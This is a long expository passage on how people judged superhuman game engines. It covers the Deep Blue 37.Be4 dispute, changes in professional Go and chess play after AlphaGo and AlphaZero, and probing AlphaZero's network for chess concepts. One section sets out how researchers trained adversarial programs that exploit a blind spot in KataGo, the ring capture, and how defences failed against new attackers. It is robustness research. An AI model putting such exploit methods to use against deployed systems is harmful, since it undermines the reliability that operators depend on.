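Kasparov recognised at once that 37.Be4 was an excellent move, but he doubted that a computer had found it. After the third game he told the audience that he knew how computers played, that only the world's top players could find such a move, and that humans might have been choosing moves for Deep Blue. A week after the match he wrote instead that Deep Blue had shown "a very human sense of danger" and that its achievement might mark a revolution in computer science worthy of a Nobel Prize. Both the accusation and the praise assumed that the kind of search he knew could not have produced the move.

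Programmers found the move easier to explain. Schaeffer and Plaat say that Deep Blue's first choice was to move its queen to b6. As the program searched deeper, its evaluation of that move fell because it found Black's compensation. It then spent about 15 minutes on the decision, instead of the usual three, before choosing the bishop move. Its search was deep enough to find everything it needed. Schaeffer and Plaat were impressed by how well the program weighed pawns against position, but they did not find the move mysterious.

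Eighteen years later, in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, the chess writer Albert Silver (2015) analysed the position with three leading engines, Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8. All three chose 36.axb5. After a little over two minutes, Komodo gave White an advantage of 0.84, where 1 is roughly the value of a pawn.

However, Komodo also found that the queen move was good if White followed it with the same bishop move. It rated White's advantage in that line at 0.97, which is too close to 0.84 to rank the two, since the searches went to different depths. White could even play the queen to b6, exchange pawns and still be winning, as long as the queen then went to c6 and left the weak pawn alone. So the greedy plan failed only because of a later capture, and Deep Blue had more than one way to win. Engines have similarly rated AlphaGo's move 37 as sound, but with alternatives about as good.

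Kasparov was therefore right that the move was strong and that rival programs in 1997 would have played differently, but wrong to conclude that something other than search must have produced it. Later engines that choose the same move as Deep Blue search faster and evaluate positions better, and the rating lists show that they improved steadily. Anyone who took his Nobel Prize remark as a warning of a sudden jump in capability would have been wrong.

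Kasparov and the machine both made another error at the end of the game. Schaeffer and Plaat report that people analysing the game on the internet soon found that Black could have drawn from the final position by perpetual check. A post from the day of the game, listed in the Chessprogramming wiki, gives the saving queen move. Deep Blue had missed the draw because it lay slightly beyond its search depth. Kasparov's team told him over lunch the next day, and he thought for five minutes before he accepted that they were right. The wiki calls the position only "possibly drawn", but Kasparov had still given the machine full credit for a win it had not yet secured.

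### Did a human help?

The suspicion rests largely on how IBM behaved. Kasparov had no games by the new version to study, while the team knew all of his. He had trouble getting the program's logs. IBM declined a rematch and took the machine apart, so nobody could set up the position again and see what it would play. Critics who commented on Albert Silver's article add that the company had a strong commercial motive. It also seemed odd that a player capable of 37.Be4 would overlook a draw eight moves later.

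Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had worked on Deep Blue, told some of the critics that IBM was indifferent because it had nothing to gain from another match and didn't feel obliged to prove a negative. IBM gave him copies of the logs in 1997 and eventually put them on its website. He also said that the logs show every move as the machine's preferred line just before it was played. One critic replied that somebody could have altered the logs before releasing them, and that only a live demonstration with the same settings would have been conclusive.

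Some of the evidence fits both the view that Deep Blue found the move itself and the view that a human helped. A 15-minute think would be expected if the search had run into trouble, but also if somebody had been consulting a grandmaster. Modern engines favour the move, which shows that a machine can find it but not that Deep Blue did. Deep Blue may have missed the draw because its search stopped a few moves short, but a human helper could have overlooked it too, as Kasparov did.

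Still, the suspicion began with the mistaken belief that no computer could find such a move. Nobody has produced direct evidence of human help. The logs can't be decisive because they come from IBM, the accused party, but a critic who rejects them has to suppose that IBM forged them as well as cheated. Most likely, Deep Blue chose the move itself and IBM's secrecy prolonged the doubt.

Later matches also supported the broader conclusion that machines had drawn level with the champions. Finley notes that Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor, drew with a version of Fritz in 2002 and lost to one in 2006, and that Kasparov drew with another in 2003. The humans failed to win these matches even though they had better conditions than Kasparov had in 1997. The programmers could not change the code between games, and Kramnik could practise against the program in advance.

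### A weakness in superhuman Go engines

Go players had much better reasons to trust their engines than Kasparov had to believe in a new intelligence. By 2022 people had been playing against KataGo and learning from it for three years, and it was far stronger than any human. Then Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo almost every time but lost to amateurs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

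The attacking program trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than itself, and it learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random weights and faced stronger opponents as it improved. The training rewarded anything that beat KataGo, whether or not it was good Go.

The first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose on a technicality of the strict scoring rules used for computer Go. A simple restriction on passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained another attacker against the patched program, and this one exposed a real weakness in KataGo's play. It led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and collapsed only when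 the loss was close, often one move before the capture.

The undefended KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this attacker, even with enough search to be well beyond human strength. More search reduced the losses, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour on high-end home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo had.

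Other programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman engines. These rates are low, but an attacker that loses to ordinary amateurs should not have won any games. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the game records and learned to carry out the attack without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it nine handicap stones. Other people have since used the same idea against several more engines.

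Wang and colleagues believe that nobody had exploited these weaknesses before, despite years of public scrutiny. Specialists did have a hint of the problem, because David Wu, KataGo's developer, had tested other engines' networks on ring-shaped groups a couple of years earlier and found that they had a lot of trouble with them. The new finding was that an opponent could steer a game into such a position almost at will.

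Tesauro had warned in 1995 that in a game without chance, a program that plays itself might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works well enough against itself. Researchers had already seen this happen in checkers and Go. In backgammon, the dice force such a program to meet a wide variety of positions. Tesauro was writing about much weaker programs, but stronger ones can evidently have the same problem.

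### The defences so far

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. This worked against the original attacker, which soon won almost no games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a defence would hold against attackers trained specifically to get round it. They also tried alternating between training the attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. As a third defence, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

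In the table, the amount of search is roughly the number of positions the defending program examines per move. Tseng and colleagues put the superhuman threshold for the December 2023 network at 64.

| Defending program | Search per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
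| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers used some version of the ring. The versions look much alike to a human and are about equally easy to stop, but a defence against one did not reliably work against the next. Wu confirmed in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language summary of the work, that the later attacks on the repeatedly trained program and the transformer also used versions of the ring. Tseng and colleagues found one attack that worked differently, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at a search of 512 but was less effective against deeper search.

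The defences did make attacks require more computing. According to *Beyond the Board*, the attacker that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when the network searched 16 times as many positions. Another new attacker, trained with under 5% of the computing spent on the repeatedly trained program, won 81% of games against it when the program searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Blocking any known attack takes fairly little computing, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their own nine rounds, though, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

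Wu had suggested that KataGo's neighbourhood-based network caused the weakness, because it might judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng's team had to train their own transformer to test this. It was weaker than KataGo, but they estimated that it reached top human level with enough search. It failed in the same way, so self-play is now the most likely cause. KataGo adopted transformers in 2026. In *Transformers are here*, AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, promises fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but that claim is about normal positions. Nobody seems to have published a test of the new networks against newly trained attackers, and Tseng's results give little reason to assume that the change of design has solved the problem.

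The engines are still strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour in each game. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the handicap at about 17 points. Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. He lost the first game badly, then won the next two by avoiding fights and holding on to territory, as the Korean daily 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) also reports.

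The best player in the world needed a two-stone handicap and plenty of time to win by normal means, while Pelrine, who is not a professional, could give an earlier version of KataGo a nine-stone handicap and still win with the ring. Professionals were right to accept that KataGo was stronger than they were, but it would have been a mistake to assume that it was better than a human in every position, and watching it play well could not have revealed that mistake.

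### Which mistakes the checks can reveal

Rollouts of the slot and of Sylvester's 4-4 began with a disagreement between a program and the experts. Checks that start this way are good at finding misses but poor at finding false alarms, because people seldom use hours of computing to test a machine's play that everyone already likes. Woolsey's method of testing every difficult decision can find both.

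Later checks of Deep Blue's games revealed false alarms about what its moves meant. Kasparov correctly judged 37.Be4 to be a good move but was wrong about where it came from. If Campbell is right about the rook move, Kasparov also mistook a random choice for deep thought. Checking a move with a stronger engine can quickly correct that kind of mistake. Correcting a belief about how a machine found a good move requires access to its logs or its programmers, and IBM controlled both in 1997.

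The attacks on Go programs showed that an advance covered a narrower range of positions than it had seemed to. This false alarm lasted about three years from KataGo's release, until researchers used a substantial amount of computing to search deliberately for failures. The discovery also limits how well engines can judge older games. Several separately trained engines shared the same weakness, so their agreement about a move is weaker evidence than it appears, at least in positions that their own games seldom reach.

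## How quickly professional players changed their own play

KataGo plays an opening in every game against itself, so its weakness with large rings matters little in that phase. Researchers have therefore used KataGo, and the similar engine Leela Zero, to grade professional Go moves from several decades. Professionals aren't allowed to consult an engine during a game, so a change in their moves reflects something they learned beforehand. Backgammon players recall giving up the slot within about three years, but game records can date such a change more precisely than recollections can.

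### Grading 5.8 million moves

Shin and colleagues scored 5,857,513 moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. In every position they had KataGo choose its own move. They then compared its estimate of the player's winning chances after that move with its estimate after the move the player had actually made. Their decision quality index is

quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move),

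in percentage points. If KataGo gives the player a 52% chance after its own move and 49% after the player's, the player's move scores 97.

The study estimated the effect of each year on quality of play while holding the player constant, so that a change in who was playing would not look like a change in quality. Quality rose very little over the first 66 years and then climbed steeply after 2016 and 2017.

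Their second measure, the novelty index, works like the test for a theoretical novelty in chess. They compared each game with all earlier games in the database and found the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before. If a game's first nine moves match an earlier game but its first ten match none, move 10 is the new move and the novelty index is 60 − 10 = 50. A game whose first new move was move 7 would score 53.

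The index tends to fall over time because the database of known sequences grows, so a game has to go further to leave them all. It fell for decades, then rose sharply after superhuman engines arrived, as professionals started to leave known sequences earlier.

KataGo's win percentages exaggerate how much a move matters between humans. *PGD* (Gao 2022), a dataset of 98,043 professional games, allows a rough conversion. When White received 4.5 extra points for moving second, KataGo gave Black a 64% chance at the start, and Black won 55% of the games. When White received 7.5 points, KataGo gave Black 39%, and Black won 47%. KataGo's estimates therefore differed by 25 percentage points, while the actual results differed by fewer than nine. The comparison is loose because different players in different periods played under the two rules, but it suggests dividing differences in KataGo's percentages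 by about three.

### Did the new moves get better?

To link the two measures, Shin and colleagues fitted a regression to all the scored moves:

quality = β₁ × After + β₂ × New + β₃ × (After × New) + effects for the move number and the player.

"After" is 1 for moves played after the advent of superhuman AI and 0 for earlier ones. "New" is 1 for the move that takes a game out of the record and 0 for every other move. The coefficient β₃ measures how much more the new moves improved than the others did. The estimates were β₁ = 0.598, β₂ = −0.608 and β₃ = 0.515, which give these average scores relative to ordinary moves in the earlier period:

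| | Before superhuman AI | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | 0.598 | +0.598 |
| New moves | −0.608 | 0.505 | +1.113 |
| Gap | −0.608 | −0.093 | |

New moves had been about 0.61 points worse than other moves, and the gap shrank to about 0.09. The standard errors are only about 0.01 to 0.02, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The earlier gap suggests that before strong engines existed, a professional who distrusted a colleague's new move was right on average, though by a small margin. That scepticism was a poor guide to AlphaGo's moves because it was based only on new moves by humans.

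The paper's title says that AI can improve decisions "by increasing novelty", but the regression supports this only weakly. Each game has only one first new move among the 60 or so that Shin and colleagues scored. The extra improvement of 0.515 points in that move adds less than 0.01 points to the average improvement per move, which was about 0.6. Novelty could still matter indirectly, if an early departure leads to positions in which players choose better, but the regression counts those later moves as "other moves". Shin and colleagues leave open whether more novelty caused better play.

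Part of the 0.515 may also reflect where in the game new moves tend to occur. The regression accounts for some move numbers being harder than others, but not for play having improved more at some move numbers than at others. More than half of all the new moves come before move 10, so this would affect the result if professionals improved most in the first few moves.

The study has no control group, because every professional was exposed to AlphaGo's victories at the same time. The "advent" spanned several events in 2016 and 2017, so the yearly figures can't separate the effect of the Lee match from that of Master's online games or the first public engines. The novelty index measures what humans played, which may differ from what they thought of the machines. A professional could admire a move like AlphaGo's move 37 for years without getting a position in which to try it.

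### Could players simply have memorised engine moves?

Both indices would rise if professionals had memorised engine openings, even if they played no better after the memorised moves. Shin and colleagues tested for this in several ways.

The researchers first removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and the quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016. Next they split the games into blocks of ten moves and found that quality also rose in moves 21 to 50. By move 21, nearly every game has reached a position that has not been recorded before, so nobody can have memorised the best reply to that exact position. They then looked only at replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's preferred line. These replies had also improved, even though a player who had memorised that line could no longer follow it.

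The other two tests concerned novelty. New moves that differed from KataGo's choice also came earlier in the game than before, so players weren't only copying its novelties. Shin and colleagues then generated 600,000 moves in games between engines and added them to the database as if they had been played just before superhuman AI arrived. A human who copied one of these sequences would no longer get credit for a new move, but the rise in the novelty index hardly changed.

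These results rule out the crudest form of memorisation, in which players reproduce only KataGo's first choices. They are weaker evidence against looser kinds of copying. An engine often rates several moves as nearly equal, and a player may have learned the second choice, or the first choice of a different engine. At 60 moves a game, the 600,000 added moves amount to about 10,000 openings, a small sample of what professionals could have seen on their own computers. A player can also copy a local pattern, such as a standard corner sequence, into a new whole-board position.

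### When the improvement began

AlphaGo's match against Lee gave professionals five games to study, but they couldn't check what AlphaGo would have played in other positions. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), by two members of the same group and another colleague, examines whether watching was enough to improve professionals' play. It compares 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020 with the moves Leela Zero would have chosen. On average, the professionals' moves had a win probability 3.52 percentage points lower than Leela Zero's.

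The games fall into three periods: before AlphaGo's win in March 2016, between that win and the release of Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, and after the release. The shortfall barely changed between the first period and the second. It dropped clearly in the third, but only in each player's first 50 moves. Between their 51st and 140th moves, professionals with two years' access to a superhuman engine did no better than professionals in 2014.

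South Korean players doing military service are the nearest thing to a control group in the literature on Go. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months, and players in the army had little time and no powerful computer for studying with an engine. Their shortfall stayed roughly flat after Leela Zero appeared, while that of the other players shrank. However, conscripts also play at most one tournament game a month and miss ordinary practice, so the lack of an engine may not fully explain the difference.

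Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned not only from Leela Zero's actions but also from its reasoning, by which they mean the candidate moves it displayed, the winning chance for each and the continuation it expected. But players gained the ability at the same time to enter any position, including every position from their own lost games, and get an answer within seconds. The study can't establish whether the explanations helped or only the unlimited supply of answers did.

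*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier date for the change, February 2017, when an update gave Leela, an older program, a neural network like AlphaGo's and made it the first public engine stronger than the best humans. The data cover 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019, limited to the first 30 moves of each game. Before the update, the average move was 2.47 points worse than the engine's choice. Afterwards, the gap was on average 0.756 points, or 30.5%, smaller.

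That average hides a gradual process. Choi and colleagues also fitted a version in which the gain could grow over time. If q counts quarters from the start of 2015, the gain over the old trend was

gain = −1.007 + 0.116q.

This line gives 0.15 points in the second quarter of 2017 (q = 10) and 1.31 at the end of 2019 (q = 20). It implies that players had made half of that gain by about the middle of 2018, a little over a year after the Leela update and more than two years after the Lee match. A straight line can't show when the gain levelled off, but *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises Choi's results as reaching a plateau less than two years after the update, which puts full adoption less than three years after the Lee match.

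The fitted line also helps to reconcile the two studies. Extended backwards, it reaches zero at about the beginning of 2017. An improvement that started then and grew slowly would barely show in an average over March 2016 to October 2017, but would be clear in the years after that. So Leela Zero need not have been a turning point. The line also doesn't show that the improvement began with the Leela update, because Master had completed its 60 wins only a month earlier, and players could study those games too. In both studies, little changed in the first nine months or so after Lee's defeat, although professionals had accepted within days that AlphaGo was extraordinarily strong.

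Because nearly everyone improved, the gain hardly helped anyone to win. By the rough conversion above, a gain of 0.6 points a move over 30 of a player's own moves would raise the chance of winning by about six percentage points, but only against an opponent who had not improved. However, Choi and colleagues found that move quality improved by 0.2 to 0.27 points more among players under 27 than among older players. The older players had access to the same engines, so this difference probably understates how much the engines helped.

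### The early 3-3 invasion

The early 3-3 invasion shows how quickly a single player could react. A 3-3 invasion gives the invader a small territory in the corner and the defender a wall facing the rest of the board. Professionals had always invaded this way later in the game, but they considered it a poor trade in the first dozen moves because the board was still mostly empty and the wall would have plenty of room to be useful.

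Master played early 3-3 invasions in some of its online games in December 2016 and January 2017. On 23 May 2017, in the first game of his match against AlphaGo, Ke Jie played the 3-3 invasion himself at move 7. Within five months of losing to Master, the world's top-ranked player had taken up an idea he would have been taught to avoid. He lost that game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. The invasion became a routine opening move among professionals over the following years.

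The published averages don't show how routine the 3-3 invasion became, because they pool all opening moves. A proper count would measure how often players invaded at 3-3 each month within, say, the first 20 moves. It would then divide that by the number of corners where the invasion was possible, since players who expect it may stop placing stones where it works. Ke's game would be one early data point, and a single experiment by a strong player is much weaker evidence of acceptance than a thousand ordinary games.

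### How large was the change?

The changes after AlphaGo look less exceptional when compared with earlier changes in professional play. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, used professional records from more than four centuries. According to Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, he found that openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then settled down. Beheim also mapped the games, placing those with similar first 50 moves close together. Players in what he calls the Imperial Era had already moved into several new regions of this map, long before Go programs existed. In the later Internet Era, players mostly refined the openings they had and abandoned some.

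Cerioli and colleagues measured a different aspect of style, which they call strategic tension. KataGo can estimate who will end up owning each point of the board. They placed a test stone at random, recorded how these estimates shifted for every group of stones and every disputed area, and repeated this several times. They then linked groups and areas whose estimates shifted together, with stronger links between those close to each other. The tension of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting network, which is high when many parts of the board depend on one another.

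In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed above its pre-2008 level. Professionals seem to have become more willing to leave several fights unresolved at once, as engines do. Better play alone would not explain the rise, because among amateurs tension falls as skill increases.

It is less certain that they learned this from engines. Cerioli and colleagues link the start of the rise to early programs based on rollouts, such as Crazy Stone. But in 2008 a program of that type still needed nine handicap stones to beat a professional, and it is hard to see what a professional would have copied from it. The rise is at least as likely to have come from a stylistic trend already under way among humans. The data are also grouped into four-year periods of about 150 games each. The peak period therefore includes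 the months before the Lee match, so the data can't show that AlphaGo's arrival came first.

### The rook's pawn in chess

AlphaZero's best-known contribution to human chess is the advance of the rook's pawn, which starts on the edge of the board in front of the rook. White pushes it to the sixth rank if possible, where it takes away squares around the black king. Doknjas (2022), in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, stresses that the idea was not new, but engines with neural networks rated it much more highly than older engines had. Players therefore revised their opinion of a known idea, and a test that looks only for moves missing from the record would overlook this change.

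The steps are easier to date in chess than in Go because so few AlphaZero games were public at first. Bilalić and colleagues list them in order. DeepMind released ten games in December 2017 and another 200 a year later. In 2018 the free engine Leela Chess Zero made the same method available to anyone with a suitable computer. In January 2019 Sadler and Regan published *Game Changer*, a book of AlphaZero's games with a whole chapter on advancing the rook's pawn. In June 2019 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, said that AlphaZero's influence had made him "a very different player in terms of style".

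Doknjas sees the clearest effect in the Grünfeld Defence, an opening in which Black places a bishop in front of the king, where an advancing rook's pawn can harass it. A sharp line against the Grünfeld became much more popular from 2019 onwards, just as top players began to use neural-network engines widely. This suggests that players took roughly one to two years from the first public games to adopt the idea. But he gives no counts, and he had just written a book about these engines' influence. Grandmasters also copy each other's successful openings, so some players may have learned the line from Carlsen's circle rather than from a computer.

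The best chess players' moves became steadily more accurate from 1985 to 2021, with no break in the trend when neural networks arrived. Bilalić and colleagues used a modern version of Stockfish to grade 11.6 million moves by each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors, top 20 seniors and their opponents, then searched for dates at which the trend in accuracy changed. Only the juniors made a marked jump, and that was in the late 1990s, as personal computers and the internet spread.

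This result contrasts less with Go than it seems. Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves of each game because elite players know them from theory, but this removes much of the phase in which preparation with engines helps. The Go studies found their clearest gains in the opening. Chess players had also been training with superhuman engines for more than a decade by 2017, while Go professionals went from no useful engine to a superhuman one. The chess data also stop in 2021, only a year after Stockfish adopted a neural network. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, an earlier analysis of 2.8 million moves by Bilalić and Vaci, did find a substantial gain from neural networks, so the result seems to depend on the sample and the method.

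Game results may also show how quickly players changed their play. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove found that the share of draws in classical chess rose by about four percentage points between the autumn of 2020, when much stronger free engines appeared, and the end of 2021. Players' ratings hardly moved, as one would expect if everyone's preparation improved together, since a rating only compares players with each other. But tournament chess was also recovering from the pandemic in those months, and a change in who was playing could have affected the share of draws.

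### Understanding or imitation?

Professional Go players now train with engines every day, and some evidence suggests that they simply imitate them. Gao found that after 2016, players' agreement with KataGo's preferred moves jumped in the first 50 moves of a game but rose far less in later moves. He concludes that professionals imitate the engine where they can. Choi and colleagues found that after the Leela update, younger players' rate of agreement with the engine's first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more than older players' did. For agreement with any of its top five choices, the difference was only 1.8 points. This also suggests imitation, because players who had absorbed general principles should often play the engine's second or third choice, which is usually nearly as good.

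Such agreement figures need a baseline, since strong players and engines often agree because the best move is obvious to both. About 40% of all the professional moves that Shin Minkyu's group scored matched KataGo's, and most of the years in that sample predate strong engines. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo matches AI's choice more than 37% of the time, which need not mean heavy copying. The two figures probably cover different parts of the game, so they don't show that Shin Jin-seo copies less than his predecessors.

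Copying also explains why professional Go players' openings have become more alike, even though players now depart from previously recorded games earlier than before. In *Standing on the Shoulders of AI* (2023), Choi and colleagues examined 69,974 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and found that play had become concentrated on fewer standard patterns, especially among the most skilled players. If hundreds of professionals drop the old openings and adopt the same few new ones, novelty rises at first while variety falls. In chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that groups that had received more feedback from engines used a narrower range of openings, with a correlation of −0.59, although players who seek out such feedback may differ in other ways.

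The best evidence that players gained some understanding is that they improved in positions they could not have seen before. They replied better when an opponent left the engine's line, and chose better moves after move 20. They must have learned something general from the engines, perhaps a better sense of what a corner or a wall is worth. But this knowledge did not help them far into the middle of the game. Cerioli and colleagues found that, in positions where either side could still win, recent professionals made almost no serious errors (a loss of three points or more) in the first 40 moves, but made them on 5% to 10% of moves between 80 and 150.

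Players may also have improved their judgment without being able to explain why. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says in *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* that top players have not yet deduced the general principles behind AI moves. If she is right, professionals adopted the early 3-3 invasion largely because they trusted the engine's numbers, so its popularity is not independent evidence that the move is good. The same applies to most ideas players have adopted since 2017. Earlier, a professional who copied a machine's move risked a game on their own judgment of it. Ke Jie did this in May 2017, when few of his colleagues had an engine that could check the move.

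## Studies in which grandmasters examined a program's ideas

Most professionals have studied engines on their own, entering a position and reading off the preferred move. DeepMind gave a few grandmasters much more material, in the form of large collections of AlphaZero's games, games between versions from different stages of its training, or puzzles drawn from the workings of its network. These grandmasters also had plenty of time and were not competing. Their judgments therefore give a rough idea of how well experts can understand a machine's ideas under good conditions.

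### AlphaZero's reception

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, 25 with White and three with Black, and drew the other 72. It searched 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate its practice games.

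DeepMind released ten games, all AlphaZero wins, so grandmasters formed their first impressions without seeing any of the draws. Peter Heine Nielsen, who coached Magnus Carlsen, said he had always wondered how a superior species would play chess and now felt that he knew. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the match conditions. Stockfish was designed to save time for critical positions, but it could not do so because both programs had exactly one minute a move. The version used was a year old, and it ran 64 search threads with only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, which he considered far too little. He expected many more draws under normal conditions.

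DeepMind answered most of these objections in the journal Science in December 2018. In a new match of 1,000 games, Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory and three hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839. Under the rating formula, its 64% score in the first match corresponds to a lead of 100 points, and its 57% score in the second corresponds to a lead of 52 points. So Romstad was right that the first match's conditions had exaggerated the margin, but AlphaZero was still the stronger program. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish.

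Players could not tell from the games how general the method was. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls it remarkable that one procedure could learn chess, shogi and Go, but notes that each game needed its own network and that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

For *Game Changer*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had access to thousands of AlphaZero's games and to DeepMind's team. They could therefore look for patterns across many games, such as giving up material for lasting activity and restricting the opponent's king. Such patterns are much better evidence of a program's style than one striking move. But the book explains AlphaZero's play in terms that human players already use, so it was less likely to reveal an idea those players had no term for.

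### Human concepts inside the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network itself contained anything like human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. A neural network processes a position in layers, each of which turns it into a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers took a concept that a computer can score, such as how safe the king is, and tried to predict the score from the activations with a weighted sum:

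predicted score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b,

where the z's are the activations, and the weights w and the constant b are chosen to fit 100,000 positions from human games. They then tested this "probe" on 30,000 other positions. They repeated the procedure for more than a hundred concepts, for every layer, and for networks saved at many stages of training.

The preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that many concepts became much easier to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps. At 64,000 steps, a probe of the tenth layer could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish 8's overall evaluation. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's own evaluation from the difference in piece counts, and the implied piece values settled close to the conventional ones by 128,000 steps.

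A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. The probes also worked less well on some concepts in the later layers, where Stockfish's measure of material became harder to predict after 100,000 training steps. This fits earlier suggestions that AlphaZero weighs material differently, but the information may instead have been present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in another network of grandmaster strength. Probes for concepts such as control of the centre were up to 85% accurate in its early layers but only 50% to 65% accurate in the deeper ones. Human concepts may therefore be better at describing how these networks encode a position than how they choose a move.

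### Kramnik's reading of four versions

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the AlphaZero study, examined games between versions of the program saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps. He had 100 games from each pairing and gave his assessment before seeing the study's other results. This was close to a direct test of whether an expert can follow a machine's growing ability.

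| Pairing (training steps) | Later version's wins | Earlier version's wins | Main improvement, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 v 32,000 | 100 | 0 | Assessing material in complex positions |
| 32,000 v 64,000 | 79 | 1 | Judging king safety and long-term sacrifices |
| 64,000 v 128,000 | 52 | 8 | Telling which attacks would succeed |

The paper gives 20 draws for the last pairing, which would make only 80 games, so the true figure is probably 40.

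Kramnik's account agrees well with the measurements. Material became important to the network's evaluation between about 10,000 and 30,000 steps, while king safety and mobility gained weight mainly from 32,000 steps onwards. However, human beginners also learn the values of the pieces first, so a strong player might have guessed this order without seeing the games. The scores also already showed which version was stronger, and Kramnik explained what had improved. A test of whether an expert can detect the improvement itself would have to hide the results and ask the expert to rank the versions from single positions or unfinished games.

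He also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to acquire tactical skill before positional skill. The researchers tested this with ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, all chosen by Kramnik. For each pairing, the program played 1,000 games from each set. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, it gained 365 rating points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Over the next 64,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123 points respectively.

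These results support him only weakly. Chance could easily explain the first difference. The second may be partly due to draws, which reduce the apparent difference in strength and made up 58% of the quiet games but only 34% of the sharp ones. If tactics had come first and positional play later, the quiet openings should also have started catching up at some point, but they had not by 128,000 steps. They may have caught up later, since most of the training was still to come.

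The AlphaZero of 2017 overtook Stockfish at about 300,000 training steps, so the four versions Kramnik examined probably all came from earlier in training. He could describe in familiar terms how the program progressed towards the level of the best engines. It is unclear whether he could have explained the differences between two much stronger versions.

McGrath and colleagues also trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and found that the resulting networks differed in how they rated the Berlin Defence, one of Black's replies to the Ruy Lopez. Players had considered the Berlin slightly inferior for many years until Kramnik took it up at the top level. Two of the networks gave it a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and favoured the traditional reply. An expert who had seen only one of the first two could easily have credited AlphaZero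 with discovering that the Berlin was better. The results from all four suggest that the two replies are about equally good.

### Finding ideas that players lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players did not already have. They started with positions in which two late versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to show what the stronger version had learned last.

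Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations. If z is the list of activations for a position, and v is a list of weights of the same length, the product v·z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … measures how strongly the concept is present. To find v, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen with lines it had rejected. The concept should be more strongly present in the chosen line at every step t:

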